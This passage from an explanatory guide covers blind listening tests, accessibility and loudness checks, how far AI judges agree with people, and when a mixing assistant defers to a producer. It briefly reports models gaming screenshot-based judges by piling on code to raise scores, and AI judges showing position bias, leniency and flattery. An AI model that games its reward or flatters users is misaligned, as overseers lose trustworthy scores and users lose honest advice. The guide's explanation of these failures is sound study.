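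Passing the test doesn't show that she prefers either version, or even which difference she heard. If the assistant forgot to match the loudness of the two versions, she may have identified X by loudness alone.

If she fails the test, the difference is probably small for her, in that passage and on those speakers, but the versions may still sound different to her. If she can identify X 70% of the time in the long run, she will still score below 12 in more than half of her 16-trial tests. She may also have been tired, or the clip may have contained no breath or cymbal that revealed the change.

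### What the standards require

The International Telecommunication Union publishes the best-known standards for listening tests. ITU-R BS.1116 is for small flaws, such as those left by good audio compression. The listener hears a known reference and two other clips, one of which is a hidden copy of the reference, and grades those two clips on a five-point scale from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". ITU-R BS.1534, usually called MUSHRA, is for larger differences. The listener rates several versions from 0 to 100, including a hidden copy of the reference and deliberately degraded versions called anchors, which show how the listener uses the bottom of the scale. Researchers exclude listeners who too often rate the hidden reference below 90.

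Both standards measure how far a sound falls short of a reference. A producer who wants a warmer vocal has no reference because the sound she wants doesn't exist yet. Copying either standard whole would therefore be a mistake, but many of the safeguards still apply.

| The standards require | With one producer and an assistant |
|---|---|
| Random order and hidden identities | Easy to keep if a program shuffles the clips |
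| A hidden copy of the reference | Replace it with a few identical pairs |
| Practice before the scored trials | Keep one or two practice pairs |
| Short excerpts and quick switching | Keep both |
| Degraded anchors | Leave them out when choosing between two good versions |
| A panel of listeners, often about 20 | Leave it out if the mix has to please only her |
| A listening room with controlled echo and noise | Use her own speakers, then check where people will listen |

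The panel matters if the producer wants to know what an audience will prefer, because her own careful choice is good evidence about her taste but very little evidence about anyone else's. In the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a contest between speech synthesizers, the ranking depended partly on how many listeners the analysis included, and the statistical results became stable only at 30 listeners, according to *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*.

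### A ten-minute session

For the two vocals, the assistant could run the following test.

1. Choose about eight seconds of the chorus with the guitars in. Match the loudness of the vocals with a meter, then ask the producer whether either still seems louder.
2. Agree on one question, such as "Which would you use in this song?", and tell her that some pairs may be identical.
3. Play one practice pair and discard the answer.
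4. Have a program shuffle eight pairs. Six contain the two vocals, three times in each order, and two contain the same vocal twice. She can answer "first", "second", "no difference" or "I don't know".
5. Open the key. If she chose the same vocal at least five times out of six, and didn't report a preference in both identical pairs, take that vocal as her choice. Otherwise, treat the result as a tie and keep the simpler edit.
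6. Play the winner, ask whether it is the one she wants, and only then ask why. Save the settings and record her reason as a guess.
7. Play the winner once through earbuds or a phone.

At about 25 seconds a pair, the comparisons take less than four minutes. The five-out-of-six rule is lenient, because someone picking at random has about a 22% chance of choosing the same vocal at least five times. That is acceptable for an edit she can undo in a second. Before she sends the song to be pressed on vinyl, she should require six out of six, which has about a 3% chance of happening at random, and repeat the test the next morning.

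## What measurements and AI judges can settle

Choosing a lead vocal is worth ten minutes of careful listening. But a song can need 50 edits, and no producer will listen that long for each one. The assistant therefore has to settle some questions with a meter or an AI judge, which is a model that rates or compares outputs in place of a person.

Software can check constraints, such as a limit on the highest peak in a recording, but it can only estimate qualities like warmth.

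### Two grays on white

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main international standard for accessible websites, contain a well-known constraint. Ordinary text needs a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background:

contrast ratio = (luminance of the lighter color + 0.05) ÷ (luminance of the darker color + 0.05)

Luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. To calculate it, software divides a color's red, green and blue values by 255 and converts each to a scale proportional to light. For all but the darkest values, the conversion is:

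linear value = ((stored value + 0.055) ÷ 1.055)^2.4

The luminance is then 0.2126 × red + 0.7152 × green + 0.0722 × blue. Green has the largest weight because eyes are most sensitive to it.

The gray #777777 has a value of 119 for red, green and blue. Dividing by 255 gives 0.467, which converts to a luminance of about 0.1845. Against white, the ratio is 1.05 ÷ 0.2345, or about 4.48, so the text fails. The next darker gray, #767676, which few people could tell apart from the first, has a luminance of about 0.181 and a ratio of 4.54, so it passes.

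The World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes the guidelines, set the 4.5 to 1 minimum by taking an older minimum of 3 to 1 for people with ordinary vision and multiplying it by 1.5 to allow for moderately poor eyesight. That is a sensible basis for a rule, but text doesn't suddenly become readable at exactly 4.5. A designer who finds the #777777 text perfectly readable may well be right, even though the page fails. The assistant can settle whether the page passes, but whether a particular reader finds the text comfortable also depends on the thickness of the letters, the glare on the screen and the reader's sight.

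### Loudness and peaks

A loudness meter that reads in LUFS averages a recording's power over time, leaving out silence and passages much quieter than the rest. European broadcasters aim for −23 LUFS, so an assistant preparing a program that measures −18 has to turn it down by 5 decibels. The measurement shows whether the program meets the target but not how loud it feels, because a song with a quiet verse and a loud chorus can have the same average as a steady dance track.

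Software can find clipping by looking for runs of samples stuck at the highest value the file can store. Peaks between samples are harder to find. With a pure tone at a quarter of the sampling rate, every sample can miss the crest of the wave and fall 3 decibels below it. Better meters estimate the curve between the samples and report its highest point, the true peak. Measuring clipping doesn't settle whether it is a fault, because some engineers clip drums on purpose for the sound.

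### How much automated checkers find

Accessibility tools automatically run contrast checks and many others on a page. Estimates of how much they find depend heavily on what the researchers counted.

In *The Automated Accessibility Coverage Report* (2021), Deque, which makes an automated testing tool, counted individual issues in audits of more than 13,000 pages. Automated tests caught 57% of them. Poor contrast, which software detects well, made up about 30% of all issues.

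The UK's Government Digital Service built a web page with 142 deliberate barriers and ran ten accessibility testing tools on it (*What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage*, 2017). The best tool found about 40% of the barriers, and all ten missed 29%. *Benchmarking Web Accessibility Evaluation Tools* (Vigo, Brown and Conway, 2013) compared six tools with experts' evaluations of real websites. The tools found 14 to 38% of the violations and covered at most half of the WCAG's requirements.

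Suppose a site has 60 faint captions and 40 other faults of eight kinds. A tool that finds only the captions has found 60% of the faults but only one of the nine kinds. Both figures are correct, but a blind customer would care much more about the second because faint captions don't affect her. These studies are also fairly old, and current tools may find more.

| Item | Software can check | Software can only estimate |
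|---|---|---|
| Text | Whether its contrast ratio reaches 4.5 | Whether a reader finds it comfortable |
| Picture of a shopping cart | Whether it has a text label | Whether the label helps a blind customer |
| Button | Whether clicking it opens the right page | Whether people notice it |
| Song | Its average loudness and true peak | Whether the chorus sounds harsh |

A clean automated report is therefore weak evidence that a site is accessible. The US Federal Trade Commission took action against one company, accessiBe, over claims that its automated product could make any website compliant.

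### A written report of a track

Measurements can also help a language model give feedback on sound it can't hear. *AI TrackMate* (Jiang, Hsiung and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot for people who produce music alone at home and have nobody to critique it. Software analyzes an uploaded track and writes a report on its tempo, beats, key, chords, instruments, timbre (the character of the sound), genre, theme and emotion. The language model bases its feedback on that report.

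Raw measurements were of limited use. Given a list of chords with start and end times, the model identified the main chords but little else. Over two or three rounds, the researchers added statistics such as the number of chord changes and the average chord length, and a second language model picked the version of the report that produced the best interpretation. The researchers also told the chatbot to score each track in categories such as originality and memorability, because language models tend to praise everything.

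Some items in the report are much more reliable than others. A producer can check the tempo of a steady song by tapping along, while the emotion label is a program's estimate of how people would describe the music, yet the language model receives both as plain entries. The software that supplies the timbre readings also estimates warmth. One number is unlikely to suit every producer, given how much people disagreed about "warm" when Cartwright and Pardo asked them to define it by ear.

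Jiang and colleagues tried the chatbot with one person, a self-taught 24-year-old producer. He asked why his lyrics and melody seemed disconnected, although none of the measurements covers lyrics. He also asked how the song's emotional flow would change if he followed the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbot answered that "the modified version" stayed warm and gave the chorus more emotional layers. Because his question was hypothetical, this answer was a prediction, though it was worded as a comparison of two recordings.

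He found the feedback helpful, but he wanted more detailed analysis of the mix, better analysis of vocals and lyrics, and comparisons with reference tracks. Those gaps matter for the warm vocal because a report can list a voice, two guitars and a key of G minor without mentioning that the guitars make the words hard to hear.

### How often AI judges agree with people

Judges that receive the picture itself should do better, and researchers have tested them most thoroughly on interfaces. In *MLLM as a UI Judge*, Luera, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers rate screens such as landing pages and receipts on a seven-point scale for nine qualities, including ease of use and comfort. The researchers then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small Llama model for the same ratings.

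The models' scores look close to the crowd's, but so would the scores of a program that answered 6 every time, because the crowd's averages for the nine qualities all fell between 5.81 and 6.34. Claude's overall average was 6.08, and the crowd's was 6.10.

Comparisons are a harder test. The researchers assumed that people preferred whichever screen had the higher average rating, then asked the models to choose. Claude and GPT-4o agreed with the crowd on about 60% of choices, and Llama on 53%. Claude and GPT-4o did best on which screen was more interesting (78% and 75%) and worst on which looked easier to use (47% and 51%). The crowd workers hadn't used the interfaces either, so having only a screenshot may not explain the low agreement on ease of use.

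When the crowd's ratings of two screens were far apart, Claude and GPT-4o agreed with them about 90% of the time. When the ratings were close, agreement was barely above 50%. Some of that disagreement probably comes from noise in the ratings, because with a few hundred raters per screen, chance alone can easily shift the difference between two averages by 0.1 points. Ratings may also be a poor guide to preference. In a study of eight experts described in *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark*, rankings based on the experts' scores matched their direct comparisons poorly.

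These are 2024 models, and newer ones may do better. Still, Luera and colleagues seem right to advise using such judges early, when there are many rough designs and no time to test them all. A judge like this could discard the worst of ten layouts, but it would be little help in choosing between two that people rate almost equally, which is probably when a designer most wants a second opinion.

### Asking twice

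AI judges can also favor an option because of the order in which it appears, as tired listeners sometimes do. In *Do MLLMs Capture How Interfaces Guide User Behavior?*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 300 pairs of interfaces that companies had tested on real users, along with which version in each pair led to more of the intended actions. In *PerceptUI*, Bougie, Ye and colleagues (2026) report how often various models pick the winning version when it comes first and when it comes second.

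GPT-5 picked the winning image 90% of the time when it was shown second and 34% of the time when it was shown first. It favored the second image, choosing it in about 78% of trials, though its average accuracy of 62% suggests modest skill. It picked the winner in both orders for 31% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

A simple remedy is to ask the judge twice, once with the interfaces in each order, and treat conflicting answers as a tie. If these percentages come from the same trials, GPT-5 chose the same interface in both orders for about 38% of pairs and was right on roughly 81% of those. An assistant using this method would get fewer answers, but much more accurate ones. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 gives only 66% accuracy, so the benefit depends on the model.

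Bougie and colleagues also trained their own judge, PerceptUI, to explain why a person chose one answer over the others. They report that it was right 62% of the time when the winner came first, 86% when the winner came second, and 44% in both orders. These figures are inconsistent, because a judge with the first two scores on the same pairs must be right in both orders at least 48% of the time. The improvement over GPT-5 is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

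Their judge can also use a description of a particular person. On website ratings from 1 to 9, it predicted the exact rating 44% of the time with the participant's profile and 35% with a generic one. GPT-5.5, without further training, was right 29% of the time. Training also helped in *Reasoning for Mobile User Experience with Multimodal LLMs* (2026), where a small model trained for the task answered 80% of questions about interface screenshots correctly, compared with 66% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

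A producer can test an AI judge with choices she has already made. Suppose the assistant has saved 20 comparisons in which she clearly preferred one version. It can show the judge each of those pairs in both orders, without her answers. A judge that guesses would match her on 15 or more only about 2% of the time. If the judge matches her on only 11, she shouldn't let it choose anything for her.

### Judging against designers

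Professional designers are a more demanding standard than a crowd. In *AUV-BENCH* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), designers rated 1,395 web pages on eight aspects, including color, layout and typography, with three designers initially assigned to each page. Ratings from seven leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had correlations of 0.50 to 0.57 with the designers' average.

The designers didn't agree very well with one another either. The study's reliability figures imply an expected correlation of only about 0.49 between a fourth designer's ratings and the average of three others'. So the models may rank pages about as well as one more designer would. However, they give higher scores. GPT-5.4, which the researchers used as a judge in another part of the study, rated pages 0.8 points higher than the designers did on a five-point scale.

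The models were much better at picking out a damaged page than at identifying what was wrong with it. Deng and colleagues damaged 660 pages in small ways, for example by changing the size of one heading in a group that should match, and showed the models both versions. Claude Opus 5 picked out the damaged version 91% of the time, but it named the right kinds of fault and located every one in only 25% of cases, the best result of any model.

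Scoring pages one at a time was even less informative. Qwen3.8-Max gave 86% of the damaged pages the same overall score as the undamaged versions, although it could pick out the damaged version in a pair about 80% of the time. Some of the faults were mild enough that a designer might not have changed her score either. Still, an assistant should ask an AI judge to compare versions rather than score them one by one, which is also the advice for questioning people.

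The assistant should also test the judge's explanation before acting on it. When Qwen3.8-Max had diagnosed a page correctly, giving it that diagnosis raised its rate of successful repairs by 24 percentage points. When Kimi-K3 had diagnosed a page wrongly, giving it that diagnosis lowered its rate by 17.5 points compared with giving it none.

Usability experts look for problems in use as well as in appearance, and the evidence on AI judges is weaker and older for problems in use. In *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?*, Guerino and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o identified only 21% of the problems experts had found in a web system. It also reported 27 problems the experts had missed, along with several false alarms. A designer could use such a list as a checklist, but not as a substitute for the experts.

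### Right about models, unreliable about pages

An AI judge can do well on average and still be unreliable for a single choice. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) had an AI judge score web pages that eight models had built for 671 tasks. The judge used the code and screenshots to score each page against a checklist of about 26 items.

The resulting ranking of the eight models was close to people's. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the rank correlation was 0.81 using one judge model and 0.91 using another. Going by the underlying figures, the judge and the people disagreed about the order of only three or four of the 28 pairs of models.

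On 15,698 single comparisons, however, the judge agreed with people only 34 to 41% of the time. Guessing at random between two answers would give about 50%, so ties probably explain part of the low agreement, but the paper doesn't report how it counted them. Suppose people called half the pairs a tie and the judge, which adds up many small scores, almost never did. Agreement could then reach only about 50%, and 40% would mean the judge matched people on about four out of five pairs where they had a preference. If people rarely declared ties, 40% would be worse than guessing.

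A judge can rank systems well even if it is often wrong about individual outputs, because small advantages add up over many tasks. A judge that picked the better model's page just 55% of the time, with independent errors, would still put that model ahead over 671 tasks more than 99% of the time. The producer has only one chorus, so the 55% is the figure that matters to her. She learns very little about whether a judge can choose her vocal from a company's report that it ranks systems much as people do.

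### Measuring the wrong thing precisely

The choice of measure can matter more than how precisely software computes it. *VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) had three people rate how faithfully 40 generated web applications reproduced their designs, and compared their ratings with two automatic scores. One was image similarity according to CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. The other came from component matching, which finds each required button, link or field in the running page and checks its type and position.

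Component matching correlated with people's ratings at 0.66, while image similarity barely correlated with them, at 0.04. The researchers had image similarity results for only 20 of the applications, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.49 to 0.58, so a moderate correlation is still possible. But they give a convincing explanation for the low figure. Agents often fill a page with their own placeholder photos, which greatly changes how the whole page looks even if every button is where the designer put it.

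Guo and colleagues had a similar problem when checking something that looks entirely factual, whether clicking a control works. Seeing whether the page's address changed agreed with people's inspection of before-and-after screenshots in only 50% of cases, because some pages load new content without changing the address and others change the address but fail to load the right page. Checking whether the expected content appeared raised agreement to 88%. They examined only 24 controls, but the reason for the improvement is clear enough.

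### When a system optimizes the score

An imperfect AI judge is still useful for choosing among ordinary candidates. Suppose its scores correlate with a designer's taste at 0.55, and it picks the best of 16 layouts. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, the winner's score will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, while the designer's own rating of it will be about 1.0 above. She can expect a better layout than a random pick, though not as good as the judge's score suggests.

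If a system creates layouts specifically to raise the judge's score, it may find changes that do so without helping the designer. The correlation of 0.55 came from ordinary layouts, so it no longer holds for layouts made this way.

The Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, using judges that looked only at screenshots, or at screenshots and code. The models learned to write more and more CSS and JavaScript, the code that controls a page's appearance and behavior. The extra code raised their scores more than it improved the pages.

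The team's remedy was a judge that examines a page in use. A program plans clicks, scrolls and keystrokes and carries them out in a browser. The judge then scores the code together with frames from a recording of the session. Models trained with this judge scored higher on test tasks, and the length of their code stayed stable. When the researchers used it to select training examples for another model, that model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed score stays effective as the models trained on it improve, so the researchers don't expect this fix to last.

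A candidate can also beat the others without being good. In the study by Deng and colleagues, Kimi-K3's pages won almost 80% of their comparisons with other models' pages, but they averaged only 3.18 out of 5 for quality after the researchers corrected the judge's inflated scores.

An assistant could make the same mistake in a studio. If it tried thousands of equalizer settings and kept the one with the highest estimated warmth, it might well boost the low frequencies until no one could make out the words. It would be safer to generate a few moderate edits, use the estimate to drop the least promising, and play the rest to the producer.

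### Leaving the clicks to software

Software can also handle a constraint while a person judges by preference. *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* (Iwai, Kumagae and colleagues, 2025) tries this with online ads. An agency wants an ad to look good and get clicks, but designers are poor judges of clicks. In a preliminary study, the researchers found no positive correlation between designers' preferences and how often people had clicked.

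Their system shows a designer two color schemes for an ad and asks which she prefers. A model trained on past ads predicts the click rate of each. The system then chooses the next pair by a rule that extends the preference search described earlier:

value of a pair = expected utility of the better design × probability that both designs meet the click target

Suppose one pair has an expected utility of 10, but each design has a 50% chance of meeting the target. The researchers treat the two chances as independent, so the pair's value is 10 × 0.25, or 2.5. Another pair has an expected utility of 6 and a 90% chance for each design, so its value is 6 × 0.81, or about 4.9. The system shows the second pair. In a simulation of the ad task, about 90% of the designs it proposed after learning from 1,000 random color schemes met the target.

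Eleven professional designers each colored two ads, making 50 choices per ad at about four seconds a choice. For one ad the software handled the predicted click rate and the designers judged only appearance, while for the other they had to consider both. On each of the four questions about the system, between seven and nine of the 11 answered favorably, including nine on the question about stress. One designer said she was often shown "ridiculously bad ones" when the software wasn't handling the click rate. When it was, she found it hard to choose because both designs were often good.

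The researchers had told the designers that the click model was validated, which may have made their opinions more favorable. Nobody measured clicks on the finished ads, so the study shows that designers liked the arrangement but not that it made the ads more effective. The click target was also an estimate, with all the weaknesses of a proxy measure.

Audio constraints are firmer, so an assistant could offer the producer only vocals that stay under the peak limit and at the agreed loudness. She could then choose the one that sounds warmest without watching a meter.

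## Who leads, and when the assistant should give way

A producer can leave the peak limit to the assistant without losing anything she cares about. Other jobs are harder to divide, such as deciding what to try next and when an edit is good enough, and sometimes the assistant's advice will conflict with what she hears. Most of the research on these problems comes from studies of co-creative tools, programs in which a person and an AI system both contribute to one creative work.

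*I Lead, You Help but Only with Enough Details* (Oh, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which 30 people drew pictures with an AI program called DuetDraw while thinking aloud. The participants always wanted to lead, and they wanted the program to explain its intentions only when they felt like hearing an explanation. They were happier when it gave them detailed instructions, which is compatible with leading because a person can receive detailed instructions and still decide whether to follow them. They enjoyed using the program even though they rated it rather low for predictability and control, so a user's enjoyment is weak evidence that she feels in charge.

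### Controls for steering a music model

In *Novice-AI Music Co-Creation via AI-Steering Tools for Deep Generative Models*, Louie, Coenen and colleagues (2020) began by watching 11 novice composers use a model that completes four-part harmony. The model could fill in most of a piece from a few notes, which overwhelmed people. One participant could hear that some places sounded bad but couldn't find the wrong note. Another wanted one part of the harmony at a time because four were too many to manage. A third wrote a dark, suspenseful tune, which the model turned into something suited to "an upscale restaurant".

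The researchers then built Cococo, which adds four kinds of control. Users can choose which voices and bars the model fills in, and pick from several versions of the result. One slider makes the new notes more or less like an example. Two others run from happy to sad and from conventional to surprising. The happy-sad and similarity sliders work by reweighting the model's own probabilities:

adjusted probability of a note ∝ model's probability × slider's weight

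Suppose the model gives E a probability of 60% and E-flat 40%, and the slider, set toward "sad", gives E-flat three times the weight of E. The weighted values are 0.6 for E and 1.2 for E-flat, so E-flat's probability rises to 67%. If the surrounding notes had made E almost certain, at 95%, the same setting would only lower E's probability to 86%. The user can therefore steer the model without forcing it to write notes that clash with the surrounding ones.

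Twenty-one novices each composed one piece with Cococo and one with a version that lacked these controls. They had 15 minutes for each piece and answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Plain version | Cococo |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the system | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| Understanding of the system | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Trust in the system's ability | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Feeling that the piece was their own | 3.8 | 5.2 |
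| Confidence in their own composing | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Effort | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Uniqueness of the piece | 5.0 | 5.1 |

The differences in effort and uniqueness are not statistically clear, but the others are, and they are large. All of them are based on the opinions of the people who wrote the music, and nobody else judged whether the pieces were better. Louie and colleagues acknowledge that simply having more controls may have produced part of the effect. One participant felt that the music was their own partly because the options were available, whether or not anyone used them.

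Working in small pieces also made faults quicker to trace, because people who had added one voice at a time knew where each sound came from. *AI Song Contest* (Koops, Newton-Rex and Dinculescu, 2020) studied 13 teams, many of which also built their songs in modules.

The controls didn't solve every problem. When the model kept producing sad music, one participant concluded that "it's probably me", and another was afraid that changing a few notes would "mess the whole thing up". Louie and colleagues suggest warning users when the existing notes leave the model few options. A mixing assistant could similarly tell the producer when the recording itself is dull, so that she doesn't blame her equalizer settings.

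### An assistant that talks back

People could steer Cococo, but it could not discuss the music with them. That was normal at the time. Rezwana and Maher (2022), in *Understanding User Perceptions, Collaborative Experience and User Engagement*, cite their own review of 92 co-creative systems, most of which gave the AI no way to communicate with the user.

To find out what such a channel would change, they had 38 people design a chair for gamers and a shopping cart for the elderly. Two versions of a program showed them sketches for inspiration. In one, users clicked buttons to see sketches. The other added a cartoon pencil that spoke, asked after each sketch whether the person liked it, and looked happy or sad depending on the answer. In both versions, the program picked some sketches at random, and a hidden researcher, rather than an AI, chose the ones that resembled what the person had drawn.

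The talking version scored 80.9 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire about creative tools, compared with 73.1 for the silent one. Twenty-six people preferred the talking version, 11 preferred the silent one, and one had no preference. Participants also described the talking version as smarter and more in tune with their thoughts, although both versions chose their sketches in the same way. Six compared the silent version to a Google image search. Each version came with its own design task, which could have affected the scores slightly, though pilot studies had found no such effect.

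The pencil therefore seemed intelligent because of how it communicated. But nine of the 11 people who preferred the silent version liked it because clicking buttons was faster, and some participants wanted the pencil to ask for their opinion less often.

### What musicians have asked for since

Designers have been slow to give people the lead. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2025) sorted papers by how much control users had over the AI. Users had no control in 28 papers, some in 16, and full control in 18. In one drawing program, neither the person nor the AI could erase a line, so people had to work around whatever the AI drew.

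An extra slider gives a producer more control over a generative music tool only if she can hear what it does. In *Composers' Evaluations of an AI Music Tool* (2024), one composer who tried such a tool wanted a slider for how far the result strays from the original idea. Another wanted a few broad controls first and the details later, after understanding what was going on. In *Exploring the Needs of Practising Musicians in Co-Creative AI Through Co-Design* (2025), musicians felt that they owned the process when they could filter and refine what the AI produced. But one participant said that "nothing would change" when adjusting the time signature.

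The most detailed recent study of producers is *AI-Assisted Music Production* (Ronchini, Comanducci and colleagues, 2025). Seventeen producers from seven countries each spent an hour making a piece of music with their own software and a tool that generates audio from a written prompt. The tool could also split its output into instruments such as drums, bass and guitar. Several said the result was not what they had in mind. Tempo was a common complaint, because a loop that drifts from the beat is hard to fit into a song. Others couldn't change just the part they disliked with the tool, so they had to generate the whole clip again or edit the audio by hand.

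Even so, 16 of the 17 would use such a tool to come up with ideas, though only three considered its music suitable for direct listening. The study used MusicGen, a model from 2023, and newer ones may follow a prompt more closely. Better models alone seem less likely to remove the need to edit, because a producer often learns what she wants by hearing something nearly right.

*Decomposing the Associative Chain* (November 2026) notes that music tools usually show the user operations, such as parameters, prompts and alternatives, but still rarely show the chain of associations that leads from the user's idea to an operation. A producer who sees a boost at 250 hertz knows what the assistant did. If the assistant adds that many people describe a stronger lower middle range as warm, she can also tell it that she meant something else by "warm".

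### Advice that reads well

Advice is a milder form of leadership than editing, since the producer still makes the change herself. Clemens and Marasović studied advice for MixAssist, their collection of mixing conversations. They recorded seven sessions of about an hour with 12 producers, two of whom took part twice and swapped roles. In each session, an amateur mixed a song and explained each decision aloud, while an expert watched the screen and helped mainly on request. They extracted 431 expert turns, each with the music the pair had just played, averaging 19 seconds. About 40% of the turns concern drums and only 9% vocals.

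They trained three audio models on 241 of these turns. Ten producers then each read the expert's reply and the best model's reply to ten requests, and could listen to the clips. The producers preferred the model's reply in 40 of the 100 pairs and the expert's in 33. They called both good in 12 pairs and both bad in 15. This is surprising for such a small model, but it is weak evidence that the model gave better advice. If the producers had had no real preference, they would still have picked the model's reply in at least 40 of the 73 pairs where they chose one about a quarter of the time.

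The model did less well when ten producers asked it about their own tracks. One felt it was sometimes reading out a description "off a wiki page". It got one producer's chords wrong. It had trouble with another's tempo and eventually told that producer to go for a walk. But an expert reported that it had detected a habit of boosting the bass too much. One of the researchers checked 100 of the model's conversations and found correct, usable advice in 35%, up from 14% for the same model before training.

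People who judge mixing advice only by reading it can prefer a reply that doesn't work, because they never try the advice. Suppose an assistant suggests cutting the guitars between 400 and 600 hertz to make room for the voice. A reader will probably approve, since this is sensible advice for guitars in general. But if the guitars in this song have little energy in that range, a producer who makes the cut will hear within seconds that it changes almost nothing, which the reader had no way to find out.

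Judging replies by reading them also favors explanation. When an amateur was confused about compression, the model explained the idea and suggested some starting values, whereas the expert moved on to the vocal equalizer. The readers understandably preferred the model's reply. The expert may have heard a more urgent problem with the vocal, but readers couldn't know that from one clip and a few lines of conversation. Experts did better when the amateur's meaning depended on the situation. When an amateur asked, "What are you thinking, 0.5?", the expert agreed that 0.5 was about right, while the model replied that it didn't understand the number.

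### The missing "yeah"

The model's behavior also depends on what the researchers removed from its training data. They kept only the expert turns that contained substantive guidance, about 67% of the total, and dropped replies such as "yeah" and "cool", including from the conversation history. The decision is understandable, because in early trials a model trained for longer began to repeat acknowledgments such as "Mm-hmm".

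But a mentor often gives way by saying "yeah" after listening to what the amateur tried and finding nothing to fix. A model trained on few such exchanges may learn that every question calls for another edit. Nobody has tested whether this happened, and some approvals passed the filter because they included a reason, such as "Yeah, I think it's okay. It's not clipping."

Clemens and Marasović's instructions to AI judges may add to the problem. They asked the judges to reward decisive replies, and their example of an indecisive one "turns the onus back toward the amateur". But a good mentor should sometimes hand a decision back. Clemens and Marasović also told the judges that asking for more information can be helpful, so the instructions don't penalize every kind of restraint.

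A producer can check for this habit by giving the assistant a few mixes she considers finished and asking what it would change. If it finds as much to fix in those as in her rough mixes, she should pay little attention when it says a song needs more work.

### When to give way

In interviews after the sessions, several producers told Clemens and Marasović that an assistant should stay quiet until asked. Another wanted it to "test my assumptions". An assistant can do both if it pays attention to what kind of claim the producer is making.

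If a user mixing a song says that the vocal sounds harsh, the assistant should accept that, even if the spectrum looks normal. She may be wrong about the cause, so if she blames the reverb, the assistant can offer to play the chorus without it. If she would rather turn the reverb down, the assistant should do that, since she can hear whether it worked.

Her preference among versions that break no limit is final. She may choose the thin vocal that the assistant ranked last, and she doesn't have to explain why. If she asks for the assistant's opinion, it should give one, preferably after she has chosen, so that its opinion doesn't influence how she judges the sound.

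Measurable limits are different, because she may not hear when a version exceeds them. Suppose she asked for peaks below −1 decibel and then likes a version that reaches −0.2. The assistant should tell her before she compares it with others: "This one is 0.8 decibels over your limit, so it may distort when a streaming service converts it. I can turn it down slightly or leave it." If she wants to leave it, the assistant should do so and note the decision in the project.

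The assistant should make its objection once. A producer who hears the same warning after every edit may give in just to stop it, and then the assistant can't learn anything about the sound from her agreement. It has good reason to raise the objection again only if something changes, such as when she decides to send the song to a broadcaster with stricter rules.

Harm to other people also justifies an objection, even when the overseer is delighted with the result. A designer may like pale gray captions (#999999) on white and read them easily, but their contrast ratio is only about 2.8, so some of her readers will struggle. The assistant should tell her the ratio and explain that her own eyesight doesn't show whether others can read the captions. That is probably enough for faint captions, but if she wants a video to flash rapidly in a way that could trigger a seizure, and still insists after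 hearing the risk, the assistant should decline to add the effect.

| What the person says | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| "The vocal sounds harsh." | Accept it and look for a cause. |
| "It's harsh because of the reverb." | Offer to play it without the reverb. |
| "I prefer the thin one." | Use the thin one. |
| "Leave the peaks over the limit." | Give the reason against it once, then leave them. |
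| "I can read the captions fine." | Accept that she can, and explain who may not be able to. |

These rules cover work on the producer's own song. If a client is paying for the mix, the producer's preference is final only until the client hears it, and the assistant should follow whatever the producer and client have agreed.

### Giving way without flattery

An assistant can give way to the producer's decision without changing what it tells her about it. If she keeps the thin vocal, the assistant can save that version and move on. If it calls the choice brilliant a minute after recommending the other version, it is flattering her. She then can't tell its praise for a good decision from its praise for a bad one, so she loses a source of advice.

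AI feedback on creative work tends to be generous. Jiang and colleagues had to guard against constant praise from their music chatbot. GPT-5.4 rated web pages 0.8 points higher than designers did, enough to move a page from below the middle of the five-point scale (2.6) to above it (3.4).

But GPT-5.4's high scores may reflect leniency rather than flattery, since it rated the pages with no designer there to please. Leniency does less damage because it largely cancels out in a comparison. If two layouts both score 0.8 too high, the better one still ranks first. Flattery distorts the comparison because it favors whichever version the person seems to like.

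In the study by Rezwana and Maher, a talking pencil told participants "Well done! You did a great job!" when they finished, whatever was on the canvas, so the praise was no evidence that the design was good. Twenty-seven of the 38 participants were satisfied with the design they had made with it, and many considered that design more creative. The study can't show how much the praise contributed to these ratings, because the versions also differed in voice, questions and avatar. But a company that relied on such ratings to improve its assistant would have no reason to remove the praise.

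A producer can test for flattery by sending the same mix in two new conversations and asking for its three worst faults. In one she writes that she is proud of the mix, and in the other that a stranger sent it and she doesn't much like it. She repeats the test a few times because answers vary by chance. If the assistant lists serious faults when she says the mix is a stranger's and trivial ones when she says she is proud of it, the assistant is responding to her feelings.

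She can also make flattery less likely by not revealing her favorite, for example by asking "Which of these has clearer words?" instead of "The second one is clearer, isn't it?"

### When the assistant leads too much

Design fixation is the tendency to stick to features of an example one has already seen. The producers in the study by Ronchini and colleagues may have experienced something similar. When the generated music didn't match their plans, several changed the plans. One said the tool had "redefined my project" and had not helped with the original idea. Another stretched and cut the clips and found a new direction in experimental music.

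Some of the producers were pleased with this. Whether an unexpected loop helps depends on what the producer set out to do. It may be very welcome if she has no plan, but if she has promised a client a quiet ballad, she could lose the afternoon to it. The study didn't compare the finished pieces with what the producers would have made alone, so it can't show whether the new directions were better.

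She can protect an idea by recording a rough version before she asks for suggestions. The assistant can help by offering several different versions, as Cococo does. Cococo also keeps the original next to the alternatives, so users can always reject them all. But Louie and colleagues found that when the gap to fill was small, the model's alternatives were nearly the same.

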